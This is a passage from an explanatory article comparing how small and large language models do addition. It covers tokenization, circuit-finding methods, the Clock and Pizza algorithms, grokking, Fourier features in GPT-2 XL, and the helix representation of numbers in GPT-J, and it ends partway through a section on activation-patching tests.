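# Comparing Arithmetic Mechanisms in Small and Large Language Models

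## The question and what is needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. These models can also add. Given the text "47 + 38 =", a model such as Meta's Llama 3 continues with "85", without writing out intermediate steps or using a calculator. The network produces the answer in one pass through its layers.

No programmer wrote the method a language model uses for arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the company's Claude models learn their strategies during training, and that the developers cannot easily tell what those strategies are.

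A network could add 47 and 38 to get 85 in at least three ways. It could recall the answer from training. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) may well have room for them all, but recall doesn't help with a pair that never came up in training. It could combine partial rules, none of which gives the answer alone: an odd number plus an even number is odd, numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5, and a number in the forties plus one in the thirties is between 70 and 88. Or it could run a procedure that works for any pair, such as adding column by column and carrying the one. All of these produce 85, so researchers can't tell them apart by test scores and have to look inside the network.

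Studies disagree about how language models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports partial rules, carried out by heuristic neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the score of answers that fit it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a general procedure, the Clock algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. The choice of models does not explain the difference, since both papers cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two openly available models of six to seven billion parameters, and each include an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

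Other researchers have examined single-layer networks, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and, in less detail, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Together, these results raise the further question of whether a larger or more capable model adds numbers the way a smaller one does, with refinements, or does something else.

### From text to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, the units it reads and writes, rather than working on characters directly. In Llama 3, every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token, so "47 + 38 =" is four tokens: 47, +, 38 and =. The answer, 85, is also one token, so the model can give it in a single prediction.

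Other models split numbers into tokens differently. Many older ones give a number its own token only if it appeared often enough in a body of text, so 710 may have a token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Qwen models and the early Llamas give each digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). These differences limit how widely the main results apply, because most of the detailed studies use models that put several digits in one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that the same analysis might give different results for a model that splits numbers into digits.

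At each token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, and both add their output to the stream. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write this as a running total:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

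GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so each position receives 96 such additions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the "=" position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get the sum right, the model must give 85 a higher score than 84, 75 and every other token.

Attention heads, the parts of an attention block, copy information from one position to another. The vector at "=" starts with no information about 47 or 38, so heads have to copy it there.

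Each MLP neuron then takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is how strongly the neuron fires, and the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that strength. For example, a neuron might fire when the answer to an addition problem is between 80 and 90, and add a vector that raises the scores of the tokens 80 to 90.

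That describes a plain MLP. In a gated MLP, which Llama uses, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this affects how Llama adds, so the difference may matter when comparing models.

### Remainders and last digits

Much of the evidence concerns remainders. The expression "47 mod 10" means the remainder after dividing 47 by 10, which is 7. A positive whole number mod 10 is always its last digit, because the other digits count tens, hundreds and so on, which 10 divides exactly. 47 mod 2 is 1, because 47 is odd, and 47 mod 5 is 2.

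Remainders can be added without knowing the full numbers. Here is the example sum in all three:

| | 47 | 38 | Remainders added | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| mod 5 | 2 | 3 | 5, which leaves 0 | 0 |
| mod 10 | 7 | 8 | 15, which leaves 5 | 5 |

A number's remainders when divided by 2 and by 5 together determine its remainder when divided by 10, because 10 is 2 times 5 and those two share no factor. For example, an odd number divisible by 5 must end in 5. The periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore probably reflect the way people write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on sums in base 10 and another on sums in base 15. The base-10 model came to represent remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 model came to represent remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

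The last digit alone does not determine a sum, since 75, 85 and 95 all end in 5. An estimate within four of the sum is enough to choose between them. Several of the proposed mechanisms divide addition in roughly this way, with one part estimating the sum and another computing its last digit.

### How researchers test an explanation

A circuit is the subset of a model's components responsible for most of its performance on a task. The circuit for 47 + 38 would include the attention heads that move information about the two numbers to the "=" position, but not a head that only tracks quotation marks.

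The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual method. For addition, a researcher might run the model on an original prompt, "47 + 31 =", and save its internal values, then run it on an altered prompt, "47 + 38 =", while replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from 85 towards 78, the component carries information about the second number. This swap won't detect a component that deals only with the 47, because the 47 is the same in both runs. The direction of the swap also matters, because a component can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient to restore it, or the reverse. Patching from the original run into the altered one, as here, tests whether the component is sufficient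 to restore the original answer, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary for that answer.

Ablation is a blunter method. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or fixes it at its average over many sums, and checks what the model can no longer do. If ablating a neuron that responds to odd answers changes the model's answer from 85 to 84, the neuron was contributing to the correct answer. Fixing the output at its average is gentler because it preserves information common to all the sums, such as that the answer should be a number.

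Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit retains when the experimenter ablates everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

where M is the score of the correct answer in the full model, C its score when only the circuit is working, and E its score when every component sits at its average. If 85 scores 1.0 in the full model, 0.92 with the circuit alone and 0.2 with nothing working, the faithfulness is 0.72 / 0.8, or 0.9.

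These figures are hard to compare across studies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found no two alike. They also showed that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can change the score considerably. If one team reports 0.9 for a small model and another reports 0.8 for a large one, the large model's circuit is not necessarily less complete.

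A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. Given the vector for 47, a probe might correctly predict that the last digit is 7. This shows that the vector contains the information in an easily readable form, but researchers need patching or ablation to show that the model uses it.

### Extension and replacement

Developers normally train larger models from scratch rather than building them from smaller ones. Meta trained Llama 3 this way, and no neuron in it corresponds to a particular neuron in GPT-J. Unless we are comparing one model at different points in its training, saying that a larger model "keeps" a mechanism can only mean that two separately trained networks learned the same kinds of features, the same types of neurons and the same steps.

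If the larger model extends the smaller model's mechanism, an experimenter finds the smaller model's features and neuron types in the larger model, and removing them still makes it fail at sums. The larger model may also have more of these features and neurons, more exact versions of them, or additional steps.

If the larger model has replaced the old mechanism, a different mechanism produces the answer, and removing the old one does not reduce accuracy. The old features may remain as leftovers, so finding them in the larger model does not rule out replacement.

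A model can also combine two mechanisms that each supply part of the answer, so that removing either one does some damage. Or each mechanism may be able to do the job alone, in which case removing one does little damage, but removing both leaves the model almost unable to do the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses together, and that models of different sizes may learn different ones.

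The replacement test has a known weakness because other components often compensate for part of the loss after an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they compensated for about 70 percent. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this effect in four models judging whether statements were true or false. Many of the components that seemed to compensate had already been counteracting the ablated part, and the ablation only removed that opposition. The ablated part had therefore mattered more than the drop in performance suggested. So a small loss is not enough to establish replacement in addition tasks either. Establishing replacement also requires identifying the other mechanism and showing that it carries the answer in the intact model.

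A change in the components a model uses is also easy to mistake for a change in its method. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three attention heads in one layer during training. One head contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the two heads that had mattered earlier improved the result. New heads had taken over, possibly to do the same job. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) similarly reports that in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the components in a circuit can change even late in training, and larger models use more of them, but the circuits remain broadly consistent. A change in components counts as replacement only if the procedure changes too.

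How similar two mechanisms look also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for addition and five other tasks in five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6 percent of the circuit for a single example consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples of that task. When they used individual neurons, the figure was 3.9 percent. However, the coarse circuits were not specific to their tasks. Knocking out a circuit extracted by the same method for another task did about as much damage as knocking out the task's own. Comparing whole blocks will therefore tend to make any two models look alike, while comparing single neurons can make two sums in the same model look different. Types of feature and types of neuron lie between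 these extremes, so they are more useful for comparing models, though harder to define.

### Size, accuracy and capability

A language model's size, its accuracy on sums and its general capability are different things. Size, measured by parameter count, describes how the network is built. Accuracy on sums depends on the sums, how the prompt presents them and any special training. General capability is performance across many kinds of task, and no single number captures it.

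A model's size, its accuracy at addition and its general capability can easily vary separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the same 10,000 sums to three models of similar size, and GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent. GPT-2 XL is about a quarter of the size of GPT-J. After Zhou and colleagues trained it specifically on addition, it reached 99.74 percent on sums it had not seen, with numbers up to 260, but this did not make it more capable than GPT-J overall.

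Formatting alone can have a similar effect. Singh and Strouse gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, and it answered 75.6 percent correctly. When they added commas so that the tokens grouped the digits from the right, it answered 97.8 percent correctly. GPT-4, presumably the larger model, scored 84.4 percent without the commas.

The main models in the studies are these:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Numbers with a single token | MLP |
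|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 0–520 | plain |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | 0–520 (0–361 after a space) | plain |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2023 | 6.9 billion | 0–557 (0–520 in one study) | plain |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 0–999 | gated |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 0–999 | gated |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 0–999 | gated |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 0–999 | gated |
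| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | not public | not public | not public |

For the older models, the ranges give the unbroken run of single-token numbers. Some higher numbers are also single tokens. Fu and colleagues count 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999 for GPT-2 XL. The two figures for Pythia are 557, from Kantamneni and Tegmark, and 520, from Nikankin and colleagues.

The models in the table differ in more than size. GPT-J and Llama 3 8B are close in size but differ in tokens, MLP type and training data, so a difference in how they add may have nothing to do with scale. Comparisons within a family, such as Llama 3 8B against 70B or one Pythia model against another, hold more of these factors constant.

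## A toy network and GPT-2 XL trained to add

The adding network that researchers understand best is far smaller than any language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it only on addition mod 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The answer in mod 113 is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 20 + 30 is 50 as usual, but 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

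The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes in three tokens, such as 70, 60 and =, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30 percent), going through the same pairs 40,000 times, and kept the rest for testing. By the end the network got nearly all of the unseen pairs right, so it must have done more than memorize the training pairs.

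### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's procedure from its weights. They called it Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the Clock algorithm because it resembles telling the time. For example, adding the angle for 3 hours to the angle for 10 o'clock gives the angle for 1 o'clock.

The network begins by placing the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, with the same angle, or step, between each number and the next. A step of 360°/113, or about 3.2°, would take the numbers round the circle once. In one of the network's circles the step is 14 times as large, about 44.6°, so the numbers go round 14 times before they return to the start. This circle has a frequency of 14. If w is its step, the angle for a number a is wa. The network stores this angle as a cosine and a sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle.

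To add two angles, the network needs the coordinates of the sum, and it has only the coordinates of the two numbers. Two identities from trigonometry supply them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = wa and y = wb, these give the point for a + b. Since 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, 130 and 17 share a point, so reducing the sum modulo 113 needs no extra step.

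Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c with the same kind of identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold, so this last step is only a weighted sum.

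Here is 70 + 60 on the frequency-14 circle:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 242.1° | −0.468 | −0.884 |
| 60 | 156.1° | −0.914 | 0.405 |

The first identity gives a cosine of 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79, and the second gives a sine of 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°, the position of 17.

One circle does not separate the right answer clearly from all the others. The frequency-14 circle repeats roughly every eight numbers (113/14 is 8.07), so 25 and 33 sit very close to 17 on it. The network deals with this by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up their scores. With equal weight on each circle, four of the candidates score as follows:

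| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, performance got much worse. Removing everything except the five improved performance, reducing the loss (a measure of error that training tries to reduce) by 70 percent.

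The particular frequencies depend on the network's random starting weights. Four more networks, trained in the same way from different starting weights, each settled on three or four frequencies, but not the same ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains why, using simpler two-layer networks. Several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one with the most favorable initial size and alignment grows fastest and comes to dominate. These frequencies are unrelated to decimal digits, unlike the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models.

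### How memorised answers gave way

The network developed the Clock algorithm during training. Early on, it got all its training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to near 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. From the accuracy figures alone, the network appears to learn the algorithm suddenly.

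Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could follow the two methods separately through training. They calculated what they call the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the scores. This loss is low when the Clock algorithm can give the right answers by itself. They calculated the excluded loss by removing only those five frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs. This loss is low when the network can answer those pairs from memory.

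| Phase | Passes | Excluded loss (memory alone) | Restricted loss (Clock alone) | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | mostly wrong |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | mostly wrong |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | become right |

During circuit formation, the network keeps answering its training pairs correctly but depends less and less on memory. It still gets unseen pairs wrong because the memorised part also affects their scores and contains no correct answers for them. Once clean-up removes the memorised part, the network outputs the Clock algorithm's answers.

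This meets the standard for replacement and is the clearest case in the research on how networks add. However, the change happened within one network during training, and the method replaced was a memorised list, so it does not show that a larger network replaces the procedure used by a smaller one.

Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, drives the change. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a memorised list needs larger weights with every pair added to it, while a general procedure needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Above some critical amount of training data, the general procedure needs smaller weights than the list, and the network settles on it. They predicted that the change could also run backwards, and they confirmed this by taking a network that had learned the general procedure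 and training it further on a much smaller set of pairs. It went back to memorising and failed on unseen pairs again. Near the critical amount, a network could end up with a mixture of the two, and one such network stopped at 83 percent accuracy on unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues' own variations on the experiment fit this account. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks never learned to handle unseen pairs. When the training data included 60 percent or more of the pairs, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together, so a network doesn't have to memorise first.

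The switch may also be more gradual than the three phases suggest. According to He and colleagues, frequencies already compete during memorisation, and weight decay later removes noise and sharpens the winning waves. On this view, the procedure does change, but rough versions of some parts of the later procedure exist from early on.

Results are less clear-cut in very small networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) covers 84 networks of about 12,000 parameters each, half trained on addition mod 7 and half on addition mod 10. Some generalised and others only memorised, depending on the random start. Those that did better on unseen pairs tended to have more wave-like outputs, with a correlation of 0.37 for mod 7 and 0.65 for mod 10. But the waves did not show up cleanly in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, so a researcher who looked only there would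 have missed them.

### Clock or Pizza?

Every term in the two trigonometric identities is a product, so the Clock algorithm requires the network to multiply. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer networks on addition mod 59, one of them with ordinary attention. To take away the other network's ability to multiply in this way, they fixed its attention to always give both numbers the same weight. This network still learned to add perfectly, but they concluded that it used a different procedure, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

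This procedure also starts by placing the numbers on a circle. It then finds the midpoint between the two points, which only requires adding their coordinates and halving. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4, while the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line that runs from 2 to 8 through the centre. Each possible sum has a different line, and the network finds the answer by determining which line the midpoint is on. The procedure gets its name from the slices these lines cut the circle into.

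To treat the two ends of a line alike, the network needs absolute values, which its MLP neurons can easily compute. The scores that result are close to the Clock scores with an extra factor in front:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It shrinks to zero when they are opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 are on a clock face. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, where all the lines cross, so the network can't distinguish their sums. It therefore needs other circles, on which the same numbers are not opposite each other.

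Zhong and colleagues found these signs in the fixed-attention network. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The network's accuracy was 32.8 percent with only one circle left in the embeddings and 91.4 percent with three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent accuracy with three circles.

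They then trained many more networks with attention at various strengths between fixed and ordinary. Weak attention led to Pizza and strong attention to Clock. The strength at which one gave way to the other rose as the networks got wider, so at some strengths, widening a network would be expected to switch it from Clock to Pizza. By Zhong and colleagues' strict definition of a circle, about 34 percent of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others placed their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and how those networks add remains unclear.

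In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, rather than separate algorithms. The theorem generalizes the fact that a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine its remainder after division by 10. It can't split up addition mod 113, because 113 is prime, but a network can use approximate remainders instead. The frequency-14 circle repeats every 8.07 numbers, so it nearly tracks the remainder after division by 8, which is 1 for 17, 25 and 33. Each of the other circles picks out a different group of candidates, and the answer is the one that belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues found neurons of the expected kind in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. They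 also showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a network that handles much larger numbers needs only a few more circles.

In the follow-up *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two from the Clock and Pizza study. They examined the inputs to the first MLP layer, where sums should lie on the rim of a circle in a Clock network and midpoints should be spread over a disc in a Pizza network. Both designs from the earlier study produced discs, and so did the original Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock form is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

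Their result undermines the Clock account's claim that attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP begins. The rest of the account still holds. These networks put numbers on circles and end with scores that peak at the angle of the sum. Clock and Pizza are the same method at that level of detail, which is probably the most useful level for comparing a toy network with a language model. Researchers needed two years to settle how alike two one-layer networks are, so they are unlikely to match every step across models with dozens of layers.

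### GPT-2 XL

Ordinary addition does not wrap round, so circles alone can't do it, but there is evidence that language models use them for part of the calculation. Zhou and colleagues took GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had already trained on general text, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260. The prompts came in five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." They trained the model on about 27,400 examples, going through the set 50 times, and tested it on 3,420 others.

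The researchers converted the residual stream into scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last, to see how the answer develops. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's highest-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. Later layers narrowed down the answer. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the attention block in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers with the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10.

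Zhou and colleagues then broke each block's scores down into waves across the numbers 0 to 520. The fast waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5, so it also carries information about the remainder after division by 5.) Fast waves like these identify only the answer's remainders, and slow waves only its approximate size. When the researchers kept only the slowest wave, with a period of 520, more than 96 percent of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct ones.

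To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the attention blocks, the MLPs or both. They counted a wave as low-frequency if its period was longer than about 10, so the period-10 wave falls just on the high-frequency side. Accuracy without filtering was 99.74 percent.

| Filtered blocks | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
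|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in the attention blocks, its wrong answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly works out its remainders.

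The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Removing the high frequencies from attention alone lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs alone lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by almost 73. If the two contributions were independent, the combined loss would be nearer 23 points. The MLPs evidently carry considerable information about remainders, which the model can use when attention's share is missing. The 98.10 percent figure therefore understates the MLPs' contribution.

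### Where the waves come from

Zhou and colleagues also trained a network of the same design from random starting weights, on the sums alone. It got 94.44 percent right, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct one. Its scores and embeddings showed none of the fast waves. It had learned to estimate the answer closely but had no separate way to get the last digit right.

The original GPT-2 XL has fast waves in its number embeddings, with the same periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that these explained the difference. They tested the idea on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). When trained on the sums from scratch, it reached only 53.95 percent accuracy. They then gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings, kept those fixed, and trained everything else from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100 percent with each of five random starts.

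This is good evidence that the pre-trained embeddings contain something that makes addition much easier to learn. It is weaker evidence that the waves are responsible, because pre-trained embeddings also differ from random ones in other ways, and the experiment replaced the embeddings as a whole.

Models can also develop such waves without training on general text. The toy network learned them from sums alone because its task was to find a remainder. Fu and colleagues later found that models trained only on ordinary addition can develop them too, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If the answer takes up several tokens, producing each token requires finding a remainder, and the model learns circles. If the answer fits into one token, as in Zhou and colleagues' task, several methods work, and which one the model learns varies with the training algorithm.

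### What this suggests about larger models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models they had not trained on sums, showing each model four worked examples in the prompt. The waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out again in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. This suggests that the extra training on addition did not create the pattern in GPT-2 XL, though they did not report filtering experiments on the other models.

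They could not look inside GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's PaLM-2, so they examined the mistakes instead. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of 10 was:

| Model | Errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| GPT-J | 93% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the closed models may also use Fourier features. The errors suggest that these models find the last digit separately from the rest of the answer, which is consistent with Fourier features but doesn't favour them over other explanations. A model that added column by column and failed to carry the one would make the same kind of mistake, and so would a model with a memorised table of last digits.

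If larger models extend what these small ones do, they should represent numbers with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, and use slow waves or something similar to estimate size. Removing these fast waves should cause errors in the last digit, and removing the slow ones should cause errors in the other digits. We might also expect the models to shift from memorised sums to a general procedure during training.

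These predictions could fail for several reasons. Addition mod 113 suits a circle because the numbers wrap round, but a model that adds ordinary numbers must also keep track of their size. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. Even when a task wraps round, a language model may not treat it as the toy network would. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B handles questions about hours, days and months by computing the ordinary sum and then converting it.

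The expectation about memorisation is the least secure, because it depends on how the toy network was trained. That network was trained on one task, with the same 3,800 or so pairs repeated 40,000 times and a constant penalty on large weights. In a language model's training data, sums are scattered through a vast amount of other text. Long sums hardly ever repeat, so the model may never memorise them. Nanda and colleagues found this when they trained a small network on a steady supply of new five-digit sums. Accuracy on seen and unseen sums improved together, and accuracy on unseen sums lagged only when they limited the network to 700 examples. Short sums such as 2 + 2 are few and turn up constantly, so memorising them may remain more efficient. A language model could well recall some sums and compute others, since nothing in its training requires a single method.

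## Numbers as a helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether models represent each number as a helix, with circles for its remainders and a straight line for its size. They used the released versions of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without the extra training on sums that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL.

The task was all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a range that keeps every number and answer within a single token. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0 percent correctly, compared with 80.5 percent for GPT-J and 77.2 percent for Pythia-6.9B. All three did worse on larger numbers.

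These accuracies depend on the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark put "Output ONLY a number." before each sum for GPT-J and Pythia, and introduced Llama's sums as correct addition problems, because the models did significantly worse on bare sums. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) used bare sums with numbers up to 100. GPT-J scored 55.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.3 percent, a gap more than twice as wide as with Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompts. GPT-J's apparent weakness at arithmetic is probably partly a failure to identify the task from the prompt.

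Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it, despite its lower accuracy, because the neurons in its plain MLPs are easier to interpret than those in Llama's gated MLPs.

### One line and four circles

To see how GPT-J represents numbers, the researchers ran it on the whole numbers from 0 to 359 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They broke these vectors down into waves and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and several with long periods. The period-2 wave did not appear when they used 361 numbers, so they treated this analysis as preliminary and relied on later tests to justify including a period of 2.

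They also looked for signs that the model represents a number's size, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the first of these directions, the numbers 0 to 99 lie in order on a nearly straight line. The line jumps sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

The helix model combines the two findings. It describes the vector at the token for a number a as

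h(a) = C × B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

The first value is the number itself, which gives the straight line. The other eight form four pairs, each giving a position on a circle, with periods (T) of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a grid of weights that converts the nine values into the 4,096 that make up GPT-J's residual stream. The researchers fitted one C for each layer and used it for every number.

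The structure combines one line with four circles, whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one circle, it would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which a number's height gives its size and its direction gives its remainder when divided by the period. The periods 2, 5 and 10 came fairly directly from the data. The choice of 100 was partly a judgment, based on one of the stronger slow waves having roughly that period and on people writing numbers in base 10.

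### Adding 47 and 38 on the helix

On a circle of period T, each step from one number to the next is 360°/T. That is 180° on the smallest circle and 3.6° on the largest. The angles for 47 + 38 are:

| Circle | 47 | 38 | Angles added | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| T = 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, which is 0° | 0° |
| T = 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, which is 180° | 180° |
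| T = 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 306° |

On every circle, adding the angles gives the position of 85. On the line, 47 and 38 simply add up to 85.

The model then has to turn these positions into a score for each possible answer. Suppose it did this as the toy network does, by giving each candidate the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, with equal weight on every circle. The scores would be:

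| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 84 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

GPT-J's real scores are messier than this, but the example shows what each part of the helix can contribute. The largest circle barely separates 85 from 84, while the smaller ones separate them easily. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, suggests that this is why models have small circles, though it calls the matter an open question. The small circles give 85 and 75 the same score, so only the largest circle and the line separate them. Only the line separates 85 from 185, because all four circles give them the same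 score.

### Does GPT-J use the helix?

A formula with nine values could fit the vectors well and still describe something the model doesn't use. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with activation patching. For example, they might run GPT-J on 12 + 38 but replace the vector for 12 with the one the helix formula gives for 47. If the formula captures what the model uses, the model's score for the answer 85 (47 + 38) should rise. They measured the rise for 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums the model could solve.

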